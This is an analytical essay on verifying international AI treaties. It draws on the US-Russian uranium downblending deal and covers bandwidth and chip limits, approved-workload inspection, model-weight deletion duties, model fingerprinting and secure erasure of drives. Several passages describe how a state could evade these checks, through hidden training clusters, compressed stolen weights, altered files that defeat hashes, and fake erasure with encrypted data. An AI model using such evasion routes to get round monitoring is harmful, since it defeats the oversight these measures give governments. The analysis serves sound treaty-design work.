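In an agreement signed in February 1993, Russia committed to downblend 500 tonnes of weapons uranium, enough for about 20,000 warheads, over 20 years. According to Pavlov and Rybachenkov's *The U.S.-Russian Uranium Deal*, Russia insisted on doing the work at home because the exact composition of its weapons uranium was secret. Russian plants converted the uranium into uranium hexafluoride gas and mixed it with blendstock in the same form.

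The amount of fuel follows from the fact that mixing neither creates nor destroys uranium-235. If one tonne of weapons uranium with enrichment xH goes in, and *P* tonnes of fuel with enrichment xL come out, the other *P* − 1 tonnes must be blendstock with enrichment xB:

xH + (*P* − 1) × xB = *P* × xL

Solving for *P* gives the product per tonne of weapons uranium:

*P* = (xH − xB) ÷ (xL − xB)

With weapons uranium at 90%, blendstock at 1.5% and fuel at 4.4%, this comes to

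(90 − 1.5) ÷ (4.4 − 1.5) ≈ 30.5 tonnes.

For 500 tonnes, the formula gives about 15,260 tonnes of fuel. Pavlov and Rybachenkov, writing shortly before the programme ended, expected 15,200. Occupational Health & Safety's *Final Shipment Completes Megatons to Megawatts Program* (2013) reports that the American buyer purchased "more than 14,000" tonnes. This figure is probably lower because customers wanted slightly richer fuel. At 4.6% enrichment, the formula gives about 14,270 tonnes.

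The blendstock was 1.5% uranium-235, rather than natural uranium's 0.7%, because weapons uranium contains a lot of another isotope, uranium-234, which absorbs neutrons and makes fuel less effective. The Russians therefore made the blendstock by enriching depleted uranium, the waste from earlier enrichment, which contains very little uranium-234.

American monitors measured the flow and enrichment of the gas in three pipes, one each for weapons uranium, blendstock and fuel. In the example above, 0.90 tonnes of uranium-235 enter through the first pipe and 0.44 through the second, so 1.34 should leave through the third. Inspectors visited the plants at first, and later the United States installed equipment that took the readings remotely. Checks in the United States also continued until the fuel had left the sites covered by the agreement (Thomas, 2013, *Update on HEU Downblending in Russia*).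 Measuring the gas in the pipes could not reveal how much weapons uranium Russia still had. Outside experts estimated about 700 tonnes, but the official figure was secret.

Payment caused more trouble than monitoring. The buyer was USEC, which the US government owned until privatising it in the late 1990s. Buyers of reactor fuel normally pay separately for natural uranium and for the work of enriching it, which the industry measures in separative work units. *Energy from Bombs* (Timbie 2004) gives the starting price as $82.10 a unit. At the later rate of 5.5 million units a year, the enrichment work would cost about $450 million annually.

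Natural uranium made up about a third of the fuel's value, and Russia at first received nothing for it. American uranium producers, who employed fewer than 1,200 people, had brought a trade case against cheap Soviet imports in 1991, and the settlement barred new Russian sales of natural uranium while prices were low. Fuel deliveries began in 1995, and the uranium owed to Russia piled up at USEC. The dispute eventually stopped deliveries for more than six months. Under a March 1999 deal, USEC returned an equivalent amount of natural uranium to Russia, and a group of Western companies took an option to buy it.

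The programme ended on schedule in December 2013. Pavlov and Rybachenkov estimate that it earned Russia up to $17 billion and that the fuel generated about a tenth of America's electricity. Conversion gave both governments something they wanted, which destruction rarely does. A similar deal over data centres could also face domestic opposition. If converted clusters greatly increased the supply of computing power for running models, prices would fall, and companies already selling it would have reason to object.

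Dilution alone is a fairly weak barrier, because diluted uranium can be enriched again. The NNSA, the US agency that monitored the programme, counted 30 tonnes of weapons uranium as about 1,200 weapons, or 25 kilograms each. By the standard enrichment formula, recovering 25 kilograms from the 4.4% fuel would take about 900 separative work units, compared with about 4,800 from natural uranium. The 5,060 basic centrifuges that Iran was allowed to run under the 2015 nuclear deal could do those 900 units of work in two to three months. The uranium became practically impossible to recover because it left Russia and American reactors burned it.

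### Slow connections

Scher and colleagues propose that inspectors first determine whether chips are running existing models or training new ones. Conversion would go further and leave the chips unable to do large-scale training.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers limits on bandwidth, the rate at which data can flow, especially promising. Its example is a group of 128 chips with fast connections to one another but a very slow one to the outside. Suppose the group consists of H100s running the trillion-weight model from the first section. At 40% of top speed, it can read and write at most

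128 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ÷ (2 × 10¹²) = 25,600 tokens a second.

Each token takes about 18 bits to send, so a line of one megabit a second is ample for sending text. To train the model together, several groups would normally have to exchange an adjustment for every weight at every step, which is about two terabytes each time. At one megabit a second, each exchange would take 185 days. Inspectors would need physical access to the site but would not have to see the operator's code.

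Developers can train with far less communication than this. In 2023, Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo, in which eight groups of chips matched ordinary training while communicating 500 times less. The start-up Prime Intellect used a version of it in 2024 to train a model with 10 billion weights on up to 112 H100s spread over three continents. But those chips had ordinary internet connections, hundreds of times faster than one megabit a second. Even if engineers compressed the two terabytes a hundredfold, each exchange would take almost two days, allowing only about 50 in a hundred-day run. That is probably too few, so a limit this strict looks fairly robust.

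The bigger problem is that a group of chips large enough to run the biggest models could also train a forbidden one without exchanging anything with other groups. On the MIRI draft's assumptions, the 128 chips would reach the ban threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP in 91 days. Cutting the group to 16 H100s would extend that to two years, but 16 H100s have only 1.28 terabytes of memory, too little to run the trillion-weight model unless the operator compresses its weights.

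American export controls set a much looser limit in 2022. They restricted chips with very fast connections, so Nvidia sold China the H800, a version of the H100 whose link to other chips ran at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train its V3 model in about two months. The training took roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than three times the MIRI draft's ban threshold. In 2023 the US government replaced the limit on connection speed with one on processing power.

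### Slower chips and coarser numbers

Nvidia responded to the new rules with the H20, which has about 15% of the H100's computing speed but more memory (96 gigabytes) and faster access to it. Training depends mostly on computing speed, while generating text depends heavily on how fast a chip can read the model's weights from memory. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that the H20 would run language models over 20% faster than the H100.

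This would make a speed limit quite attractive for a treaty. About 107 H20s have the same total speed as 16 H100s, so they would also need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Together they have about 10 terabytes of memory, enough for five copies of the trillion-weight model. Owners could run large models on such chips without coming close to the ban threshold. But the limit has to be part of the chip's design, so it would not affect the tens of millions of H100-equivalents that already exist.

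Limiting numerical precision, so that chips could run models but not train them, is less promising. Models run well on four-bit numbers, and training needed more bits until recently. In 2025, Nvidia's researchers trained a 12-billion-weight model on 10 trillion tokens mostly in a four-bit format. It scored 62.58% on a difficult knowledge test, against 62.62% for a version trained with eight bits. The run took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, just under the ban threshold. The researchers kept some calculations at higher precision, so a strict four-bit limit would have caused difficulties, but it would be risky for a treaty to rely on those difficulties to prevent training.

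Software could limit existing chips, but the best-known attempt went badly. In February 2021, Nvidia released a gaming card, the RTX 3060, that halved its speed when it detected mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Within weeks, Nvidia accidentally published a driver without the limit. By May 2022, the mining company NiceHash had restored full speed on most cards with this kind of limit. A government trying to remove limits from AI chips would have far more resources than NiceHash and a stronger motive.

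The closest AI equivalent to burnt uranium is a chip that the Canadian start-up Taalas presented in February 2026. The weights of Llama 3.1 8B, a model with eight billion weights, are built into its circuits. The chip produces about 17,000 tokens a second for a single user. Owners can make small adjustments to the model, but nobody can load a different large model onto the chip or use it to train one. The model is tiny by current standards, and each new model requires a new chip, but needing a new chip would be an advantage under a treaty that froze AI at an approved level.

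### Admitting only approved work

A treaty could restrict a data centre to running models and tasks that the parties have approved, instead of limiting its hardware. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the most detailed recent design. In this design, simple devices called taps copy the traffic on the data centre's internal network and compute a short fingerprint of each piece. The foreign inspectors receive only the fingerprints. They pick some at random, and the operator must submit the original data for those to a sealed room on the site, where computers repeat the calculation. Only a verdict leaves the room, in a format both sides have agreed.

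Cankaya wants the equipment to fit existing chips, take weeks or months to install, and cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally under 1%. The design requires guards, cameras and inspections, but neither government has to trust the other's chips. It is still a proposal, and Cankaya published it partly to find out what was wrong with it.

A large data centre needs many random checks. If *n* checks find no violation, inspectors can be 95% confident that less than about 3 ÷ *n* of the work breaks the rules. After 300 clean checks, up to 1% of the work could still break them. At a site with 100,000 H100s, that is equivalent to 1,000 chips, which could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days. After 10,000 clean checks, the limit falls to 0.03%, or 30 chips, which would need over a year. Checks on this scale look feasible, since Cankaya expects an automated system to screen millions of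 tasks a day.

These figures cover only work that crosses the taps. Cankaya therefore adds other measures against hidden work, such as accounting for the chips' time and wiping their memory. A mismatch could also be a false alarm, caused by a software error or a cosmic ray that flipped one bit, so the parties would need a procedure for distinguishing these from cheating.

### Repurposing chip factories

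A chip factory is easier to convert than a nerve agent plant because it hardly has to change. Its machines print circuits from patterned plates called masks. TSMC made the H100 and the iPhone 14 Pro's processor using closely related processes. If a treaty banned new AI chips, the company could put different masks into the same machines to make other chips.

For the same reason, the Convention's rule on destroying specialised equipment would accomplish little in such a factory. The owner could store or copy the old masks, and since a wafer spends about three months in production, new AI chips could appear within three or four months of a decision to cheat. Inspectors inside the factory would have a good chance of noticing, because a wafer holds about 60 dies the size of an H100's but more than 500 phone processors, a difference visible at a glance. A cheat could design an AI chip as several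 small dies, but would then have to join them somewhere.

The packaging lines that join processors to high-bandwidth memory are a better target because they mostly serve AI chips, so destroying them would damage the rest of the electronics industry much less than closing the factories would. Memory plants are good candidates for conversion. Micron has said that high-bandwidth memory takes about three times as many wafers as ordinary memory for the same capacity, so switching those lines back to ordinary memory would roughly triple their output. Phone and computer makers began to run short of memory in late 2025 and would probably welcome the extra supply. But memory makers have recently moved a lot of production from ordinary to high-bandwidth memory, so they could reverse this conversion too.

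### How hard each change is to reverse

The times in this table are rough estimates, and assume that the state no longer cares whether inspectors notice.

| Conversion | What a state would do to reverse it | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons uranium diluted to fuel and kept at home | Enrich it again | Two to three months per bomb with 5,000 basic centrifuges |
| Weapons uranium diluted, sold abroad and burned | Start again with other uranium | That material is gone |
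| Chemical plant stripped of its special equipment | Obtain and install new equipment | Months to years |
| Slow connections between chips | Install fast switches and cables | Days to months, depending on what is in store |
| Speed limit in software | Find a flaw or obtain the maker's secret key | Minutes, once somebody has found a way |
| Speed limit or weights built into the chip | Make or buy other chips | Months or more |
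| Approved work only | Expel the inspectors | Hours |
| Chip factory making other products | Bring back the masks | Three to four months for the first chips |

A data centre with slow cables would fail the standard that the OPCW set for Rabta. It would still have the chips, power and cooling that a training cluster needs, so it would be far easier to reconvert than an ordinary office building. In 2024 xAI built a cluster of 100,000 H100s in Memphis in 122 days, including much of the work on power and cooling, so rewiring an existing site should be much faster. Banning fast switches as well as removing them would help, but switches are much easier to hide than centrifuge halls.

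A tamper-proof enclosure would make reversal harder. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a secure processor that controls which other chips an AI chip can communicate with, in a case that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. A state that broke the limit would then have to replace its chips, so reversal would take months instead of days. That report estimates that engineers could design and test one version in under two years. Until something like this exists, technical limits are mostly useful for catching a state that cheats in secret, and would do little to slow one that leaves the treaty openly.

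### When running a model is part of training it

Most of these limits rely on a distinction between running a model and training it, which reinforcement learning blurs. The model attempts a task many times in ordinary runs, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the successful ones more likely. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it indicated that it had used about as much computation for reinforcement learning as for the initial training on text.

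Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-weight model from May 2025, shows how far developers can separate generating attempts from adjusting weights. Computers around the world generated the attempts and sent them to a central cluster, which adjusted the weights. Generating the attempts took roughly four times as much computation as adjusting the weights. The cluster then sent out the 62 gigabytes of new weights in about 14 minutes.

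Sending those weights over a line of one megabit a second would take almost six days, so slow connections would still be a serious obstacle. But developers can instead train a small add-on, called an adapter, and leave the model's existing weights unchanged. Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, found in 2025 that adapters can work as well as full training in reinforcement learning. An adapter of 100 megabytes would take 13 minutes to send over the same line. Chips that are slow but have plenty of memory, such as the H20, are also well suited to generating attempts.

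Approving workloads would not stop a declared site from contributing to prohibited training. A model does the same calculations whether it writes code for a customer or for later training, so an inspector who repeats them can't tell how the code will be used. A state could openly generate millions of attempts at coding problems at a declared site, then use them to adjust a model's weights on a small hidden cluster. Sixteen hidden H100s would take 73 days to reach the MIRI draft's limit on further training of existing models, but only 15 days if a declared site did four-fifths of the computation. The hidden chips' limited memory would restrict them to training smaller models or adapters.

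*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) focused on initial training but accepted that future agreements might also have to cover inference and later training. Cankaya's paper still lists as an open question how much secret inference and reinforcement learning would matter. A treaty could count the attempts a model generates towards the limit on training, but inspectors would then have to trace the model's answers after they left the data centre and find out who had saved them.

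## What a duty to delete model weights would have to cover

Even the tightest limits on a data centre leave a model's weights in place. If a model were too dangerous to run, a treaty would have to require its owners to delete the weights, and the drafters would first have to decide which files that covered. None of the main drafts specifies the files. Miotti's text bans possession of large models but doesn't define a copy or a descendant.

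In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) considers it "prohibitively difficult" to verify that every copy of a dangerous model has been deleted. Barnett, who also co-wrote the MIRI draft, would prefer that governments prevent anyone from training such a model. Prevention is the better plan, but it fails if someone breaks the rules or the treaty comes too late. Governments would then need a list of what to delete.

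### The copies of one model

Many developers use one byte per weight for running models, which would shrink the trillion-weight model from the first section to one terabyte. The finished file is only one of many, though:

| What would have to go | Where it would be | Size for a trillion-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Finished weights | The developer's storage | 1 to 2 TB |
| Checkpoints from training | The training site's storage | About 12 TB each |
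| Backups | Other buildings, tape archives, cloud accounts | The same as the originals |
| Copies that serve users | Chip memory and server drives | 1 to 2 TB each |
| Compressed versions | Anywhere | 0.5 TB at four bits per weight, or less |
| Fine-tuned descendants | Customers and other developers | 1 to 2 TB, or often under 1 GB for an adapter |
| Models trained on its outputs | Anyone who has used it | Any size |

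Checkpoints are larger than the finished model because they hold the data needed to resume training. They typically store 12 bytes for each weight, made up of a precise four-byte copy and two four-byte running averages that guide the next adjustment. A developer who kept one checkpoint a day during a hundred-day run of a trillion-weight model would have 1,200 terabytes of them. The late ones are nearly as dangerous as the finished model, because a developer with the checkpoint from day 90 and the same chips could complete the training in ten days.

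Putting the model into service creates many more copies. At two bytes per weight, each copy needs four servers with eight H100s each, so a company using 100,000 H100s would have about 3,000 copies in chip memory. Those copies disappear soon after the power goes off, but the servers probably also store the weights on their own drives so that they can restart quickly.

Barnett adds that even tamper-proof records of a training run might not reveal every copy, because someone could reconstruct the weights from physical traces such as a chip's power use. This would be much easier for the developer than for an outsider. Compression makes any stolen copy easier to hide. Brown and colleagues, whose work Barnett cites, reported in early 2026 that thieves could shrink weights by a factor of 16 or more if they accepted slow decompression. A factor of 16 would reduce two terabytes to 125 gigabytes, which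 fits on a fingernail-sized memory card.

Models trained on the prohibited model's outputs are the hardest to define. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its R1 model, to train six smaller models based on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. The six models contain none of R1's weights but imitate its reasoning. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, three passes through them with the largest model, which has 70 billion weights, would take

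6 × 7 × 10¹⁰ × 4 × 10⁹ × 3 ≈ 5 × 10²¹ FLOP.

That is half the MIRI draft's reporting threshold. A deletion duty would also have to cover the examples, about 16 gigabytes of text, because anyone who kept them could train the smaller models again.

A duty to delete weights would have the least to cover for a model that had never left one well-guarded building. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends strong security to keep weights inside a data centre, so that inspectors can monitor every running copy there. Developers would need this security in place before training began.

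### Declaring a model without revealing it

A treaty body must be able to identify a model before it can order its deletion, but no state would give its best model to its rivals for that purpose. A cryptographic hash would let inspectors recognise a model without being given a copy. The standard method, SHA-256, turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, and nobody has a practical way to recover the file from the string or to construct a different file that matches it. A state could register the string with the Coalition Technical Body and keep the file secret. If inspectors later found a suspicious file on a server, they could compute its hash on the spot and compare it with the registered one.

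Inspectors cannot tell from the hash what is in the file, so a dishonest state could register a terabyte of random numbers. They would have to connect the registered file to the model the state actually uses, for example by watching technicians compute the file's hash, load the file and put test questions to the model.

In *Toward Algorithmic Disarmament*, Li, Zhu and Lyu propose using zero-knowledge proofs to check models without disclosing them. Such a proof convinces an outsider that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. A state could in principle prove that an answer came from the model file with the registered hash. The proofs are slow, but perhaps fast enough for occasional checks. In 2024, a system called zkLLM took just under 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights. If the time grew in proportion to size, a trillion-weight model would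 take about 19 hours.

Li and colleagues want arms control to focus on weights and training history instead of hardware. They would sort models into legal tiers using the score

R = α log₁₀(C) + βD + γA,

where C is the scale of computation, D the sensitivity of the data and A the model's autonomy. Ten times as much computation raises the score only by α, so the result would depend heavily on D and A, which inspectors would find much harder to measure.

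Exact matching is also easy to defeat. A model with a trillion two-byte weights contains 16 trillion bits. Changing one bit would almost certainly make no noticeable difference to the model, but would give the file a completely different hash. An owner could also reorder the units within a layer and adjust the next layer to match, which changes the file but not the model's calculations. Registering a separate hash for each layer would catch someone who altered only a few layers, but not someone who rounded every weight.

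American law already uses a similar standard for images. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 gives online platforms 48 hours after a valid request to remove intimate images published without consent. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) explains that platforms must also make reasonable efforts to find "known identical copies". That is useful against people who repost a file unchanged. For weights, a hash would help an honest government find a forgotten backup, but would do little against a government that had prepared to cheat.

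### Recognising altered copies and descendants

Inspectors would need to recognise a model after someone had changed it. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) defines a derived model as one made by further training or compressing another model, rather than trained independently from scratch. Under this definition, DeepSeek's six small models descend from Qwen and Llama, not from R1, so a treaty that used it to ban R1 and its descendants would leave all six legal.

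If inspectors can read the suspect model's weights, they can compare them directly with the original's. One early method, PCS, treats each model's weights as an arrow and measures the angle between the two arrows, because further training barely changes an arrow's direction. Reordering the weights can defeat this comparison. Later methods such as SELF and GhostSpec, surveyed in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), use singular values, which measure how strongly a table of weights stretches the numbers that pass through it. Reordering the table's rows or columns doesn't change these values. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) combines singular values with a comparison of directions to distinguish models that share a base from models that only belong to the same series.

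Inspectors who can only query a model must compare its answers with the original's. A method by Nikolić and colleagues gives both models the same prompts and checks whether they agree more often than unrelated models do. *Witness Overlap* (2026) tested it on 176 models. The method identified 146 of 160 descendants (91%) and raised one false alarm in 2,400 comparisons between unrelated models.

These results are good for a first screening but would be less impressive at the scale a treaty requires. Suppose inspectors screened two million published models, of which 1,000 descended from the prohibited one. At the same rates, they would find about 910 descendants, miss about 90 and wrongly flag about 830 other models. The number of false alarms is very uncertain, because one error in 2,400 is also compatible with a rate five times higher. Inspectors would need to examine each flagged model more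 closely, preferably by looking at its weights.

Other tests use different features of a model's answers. *TokenPrint* (2026) puts 250 factual questions to each model and compares the words each model rates most likely to come next. If two models each list five words and share four, they list six different words in total, so the overlap is four out of six, or 67%. The method still works on compressed models, but it measures how closely models are related and can't establish exact descent. *Stemma* (2026) sorts answers into a limited set of decisions, so changes in wording matter less. It separated related from unrelated models more reliably than earlier methods, including after compression, merging or distillation, but it assumes nobody is trying to evade the test.

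Watermarks could help detect models trained on another model's outputs. A watermarked model favours certain words in a pattern set by a secret key, and a model trained on its text picks up traces of the pattern. *Watermark Basins* (2026) looks for these traces by ranking the real key against decoys. If there were no traces, the real key would have a one in a hundred chance of ranking first against 99 decoys. However, the developer has to add the watermark before anyone collects the text, and a government planning to cheat could collect text from an unwatermarked copy.

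These tests don't help with a model on a hidden server, because inspectors can't query it or read its weights. Baker and colleagues accept a similar limit in their proposals. They think inspectors could check a rule about 90% of a large model's training data, but not necessarily a rule about all of it, because breaking the stricter rule would take only a little computation. Fine-tuning a stolen copy also takes little computation.

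Before anyone deletes a model, inspectors would have to record the singular values of its weight matrices and thousands of its answers, so that they could later compare suspected copies with it. If researchers then invented a better test, it might need the original weights, which is one argument for keeping a sealed copy.

### Weights that anyone can download

Once a developer has published a model, a duty to delete it would fall on everyone who had downloaded it. Sebastian Raschka (2026) notes in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and that a month later the model led all open-weight models on an index kept by the independent tester Artificial Analysis. Barnett puts the largest open models at around one terabyte, which takes a little over two hours to download on a one-gigabit line. Many open models are far smaller,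 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, from August 2025, runs on a single H100. Scher and colleagues put its training compute at about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times the level above which Miotti's treaty would ban possession. Every hobbyist with a copy would therefore be breaking the law, and no government could find them all.

Sharing weights with a limited group is only slightly safer. In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA models to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights on a file-sharing network. Meta asked websites to remove them, but copies kept circulating. Barnett thinks authorities might still contain a model at this stage but would find it extremely difficult to verify that nobody had copied it further.

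Governments could still impose duties on the companies that distribute and run the models. Most people get open weights from a few large websites, such as Hugging Face in the United States and ModelScope in China. Perez describes a precedent from 2014, when the EU's Court of Justice required Google to remove certain links from searches for a person's name, although the newspaper notice they led to stayed online. A treaty could require the main websites to withdraw a banned model and block exact copies, and could require cloud companies to refuse to run it. This would make the model harder to obtain and to use on a large scale, but would not affect people who already had it on their own hardware.

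The MIRI draft leaves published models in use and relies on its cap on further training, 10²³ FLOP, to prevent large modifications. For a model that uses all of its trillion weights on every token, the cap allows

10²³ ÷ (6 × 10¹²) ≈ 17 billion tokens,

about four times as much text as DeepSeek's 800,000 examples would contain at 5,000 tokens each. The cap would stop a developer from greatly extending an old model's training. It would not stop someone from specialising the model for a harmful task or removing its safety training, which usually takes far less.

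The most useful duty would apply before publication. A treaty could require developers to keep new weights private until inspectors had tested them, and forbid the release of any model that failed. Barnett classes the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as "almost impossible" to reverse, so a rule could cover every copy only before release.

### Deletion orders in the United States

The closest existing practice to a deletion duty is that of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. In several cases it has made companies delete both improperly obtained data and the models built from it, because a company that kept the models would keep the main benefit of breaking the rules. The law firm Mintz (2024) traces this remedy to the case of Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested data from Facebook users. The FTC ordered the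 deletion of "any algorithms or equations" that originated even partly from that data.

The later cases followed a similar pattern:

| Case | What had to go | Deadline | How the company showed compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everalbum, a photo-storage company (2021) | Photos from deactivated accounts, facial data created without consent, and models developed with users' biometric data | 30 days for photos, 90 for the rest | Sworn statements and a report after one year |
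| WW, formerly Weight Watchers, over its children's app Kurbo (2022) | Data collected without parental consent, and models developed with it | 90 days for models | Sworn statement |
| Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain (2024) | Facial-recognition photos and videos, and models derived from them | 45 days | Sworn statement |
| Clarifai, an AI company (2026; no order against it) | Three million photos from the dating site OkCupid, and models trained on them | None reported | Certification to the FTC for the photos, and a statement to a member of Congress for the models |

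The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* with Everalbum requires the company to delete "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part" with its users' biometric information. The order lasts 20 years and lets officials demand records, interview willing staff and pose as customers. But it doesn't specify how to erase a model or require an independent check that it was erased. According to the law firm Mintz, the company, by then renamed Paravision, reported in January 2022 that it had complied.

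The order also let Everalbum keep anything it needed as evidence in a lawsuit, as long as it told the FTC and deleted the material within 30 days after the obligation to keep it ended. A treaty would need a similar exception for weights that proved a violation, with much tighter control of the retained copy.

The FTC paid more attention to copies held by other companies in the Rite Aid case. It required the chain to direct third parties to delete the images and any algorithms they had built from them. HIPAA Journal reported that Rite Aid had 60 days to identify who had received its photos and videos and instruct them to delete the files. The FTC also barred Rite Aid from using facial recognition in its shops for five years, so it could not legally have used even an undeleted copy there during that time.

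The Clarifai case shows how late such a remedy can come. OkCupid gave the company the photos in 2014, and the FTC settled with the dating site and its owner in March 2026. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) notes that Clarifai was not accused of wrongdoing. Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reported that Clarifai announced the deletions in April. According to PetaPixel's *AI Facial Recognition Firm Deletes Millions of OkCupid User Photos* (2026), the company certified to the FTC that the photo data was gone, but gave its assurance about the models to the office of Representative Lori Trahan. By then, any models from 2014 could have been used to develop other models for twelve years.

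Perez considers verification the central difficulty with these orders, because they rely on the company's sworn statement. Such a statement is reasonable to trust when an executive can go to prison for lying and a former employee can report the lie. But a government that had decided to hide a model could order its officials to sign a false statement, and no court could punish it for perjury. The remedy may also be losing support in the United States. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) quotes Commissioner Mark Meador as saying in March that such deletions "are viewed as the more extreme measures".

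The words "in whole or in part" would be useful in a treaty because they would cover checkpoints, compressed versions and fine-tuned descendants without listing them. But they would cover far too much if they also applied to models trained on a prohibited model's outputs, because the internet is full of text written by popular AI models and almost any new model has learned from some of it. Drafters would have to limit that part of the duty to developers who had deliberately collected the prohibited model's answers for training.

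### Erasing the drives

Erasing a known copy is comparatively easy. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose guidelines many governments and companies follow, describes three levels of erasure in advice it revised in September 2025. *Clearing* a drive means overwriting everything that ordinary commands can reach. *Purging* uses stronger methods, such as the drive's built-in erase command, so that even a laboratory can't recover the data. *Destroying* means shredding, melting or burning the drive.

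Clearing is usually adequate for a magnetic hard drive, but less so for the solid-state drives in AI servers. These drives contain more memory than they report and constantly move data around to spread the wear, so an overwritten file may survive in cells the computer can't reach. In 2011, Michael Wei and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, found that overwriting single files on such drives left between 4% and 75% of the contents behind. One drive reported that its built-in erase command had succeeded when all the data was still there. Drives have improved since, but an inspector would still be relying on the manufacturer's software.

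The 1,200 terabytes of checkpoints would fit on 60 hard drives of 20 terabytes each. Overwriting one drive takes about 22 hours, and an industrial shredder could destroy all 60 in an afternoon. In practice, large storage systems spread each file over many drives that also hold other data, so owners would have to move that data before overwriting or shredding the drives. Clearing the drives inside the servers would be a bigger job. Nvidia's standard H100 server has eight chips and ten solid-state drives, so 100,000 chips come with 125,000 drives.

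Owners of many drives would probably prefer cryptographic erasure, a form of purging in which the drive encrypts everything it stores and the owner then destroys the key. This takes seconds and leaves the hardware usable. It works only if nobody has copied the key and the drive never stored the data unencrypted. An inspector who arrives afterwards can't easily confirm either condition.

NIST also provides a sample certificate for each erased drive, which records the drive's serial number, the erasure method, the check performed and the name of the person responsible. The form suits a company that wants to erase its data and needs to show that it was careful. A government could truthfully complete 125,000 of these certificates and still keep a model on one drive it left out.

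## Whether deletion of weights can be proved

When a state says it has deleted a model, it may mean that one device no longer holds the weights, that it has erased every copy it declared, or that no copy exists anywhere. Inspectors can check a single device to a high standard and, with a lot of work, every device on a list. No method can prove that no copy exists anywhere, which is what other governments most want to know.

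| Evidence | One device is empty | Every declared copy is gone | No copy exists anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of secure erasure | Strong, if inspectors know all the device's memory and have isolated it | Strong, if it covers every listed device at once | None |
| Shredding in front of inspectors | Strong | Strong | None |
| Access and network logs | None | Useful for finding forgotten copies | Weak, unless inspectors kept the logs from the start of training |
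| Interviews and whistleblowers | Weak | Useful | Can reveal a copy but can't rule one out |
| Monitoring of chips | None | None | Limits what a hidden copy can do, whether or not there is one |

### Filling a device with noise

A proof of secure erasure is a protocol in which a device shows that it has overwritten its memory. *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (Perito and Tsudik, 2010) introduced the idea as a way to clear malicious software from cheap wireless sensors. The inspector's computer, called the verifier, sends the device as many random bits as its memory can hold. The device stores them and sends them back. Random data can't be compressed, so a device that returns all of it has no room for anything else. A device that kept 128 bits of old data would have to guess 128 of the random bits, and its chance of success would be about 3 in 10³⁹.

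Sending all the random data back doubles the traffic, so Perito and Tsudik also let the device reply with a short checksum that depends on every bit of the data and on a secret key. The key is the last part of the data, so the device has to keep everything until the key arrives. With an ordinary hash, it could calculate the checksum as the data came in and discard the data along the way.

The verifier can also check a random sample of the memory. If a fraction *f* of the noise is missing, *t* checks find a gap with probability

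1 − (1 − *f*)ᵗ.

The trillion-weight model from the first section takes up two terabytes, or 0.2% of a one-petabyte store. About 2,300 checks would expose it with 99% probability. If the state had compressed the model to 125 gigabytes, 37,000 checks would be enough, which a computer can make in about a minute.

The protocol works only if the verifier knows exactly how much memory the device has, nobody has altered the hardware, and no other computer helps the device during the test. The device also needs a little trustworthy code in read-only memory. These assumptions are reasonable for a sensor with a virus, but poor for a government that owns the machine and could have added a drive to it. Perito and Tsudik point out that no software check can, in general, withstand altered hardware. Inspectors would therefore have to open each server, list every part that stores data, and unplug the network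 cables before starting the test.

The noise also has to come from the inspectors. Encrypted weights look exactly like random data, so a state that supplied its own noise could fill a drive with an encrypted copy of the model and claim to have wiped it.

### How long a petabyte takes

A petabyte is 8 × 10¹⁵ bits. Over a line of 100 gigabits a second, the noise takes

8 × 10¹⁵ ÷ 10¹¹ = 80,000 seconds,

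or about 22 hours, to arrive. That is tolerable for one storage system, but a site with 100,000 H100s in Nvidia's standard servers has about 430 petabytes of drives, which would take 400 days to fill over a single line. With a separate line to each server, the noise would arrive in under an hour, and the speed of the drives would become the limit.

samdorey, in *Memory Wipes*, describes what happened when the engineering firm Amodo Design tried this on AI hardware. A one-terabyte drive with an advertised speed of 4,000 megabytes a second slowed down sharply after the first 12 gigabytes and took about an hour and a half to fill. At that rate, one unit of Nvidia's GB200 system, with 15 terabytes of drives, could take more than a day. The firm estimates that the unit's working memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off, would take 43 minutes. Somewhat less than a gigabyte would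 stay unwiped because the machine needs it to run the test.

To avoid sending so much data, the verifier can send a short seed from which the device computes the noise. But a cheating device could then leave some of its memory unfilled and compute the missing parts when asked. The protocols prevent this by making each piece of noise depend on many others, so that recomputing one takes too long. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) surveys the field and shows the drawbacks of this approach. An early version from 2011 needs four times as much work whenever the memory doubles. A faster one from 2014 can prove only that the device has erased 1/32 of its memory, which on a petabyte store would leave 969 terabytes in doubt. Gil-Pons and colleagues also tested seven protocols on small devices and found that all were feasible but none was best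 in every setting. The largest device had 440 kilobytes of memory, about two billion times less than a petabyte.

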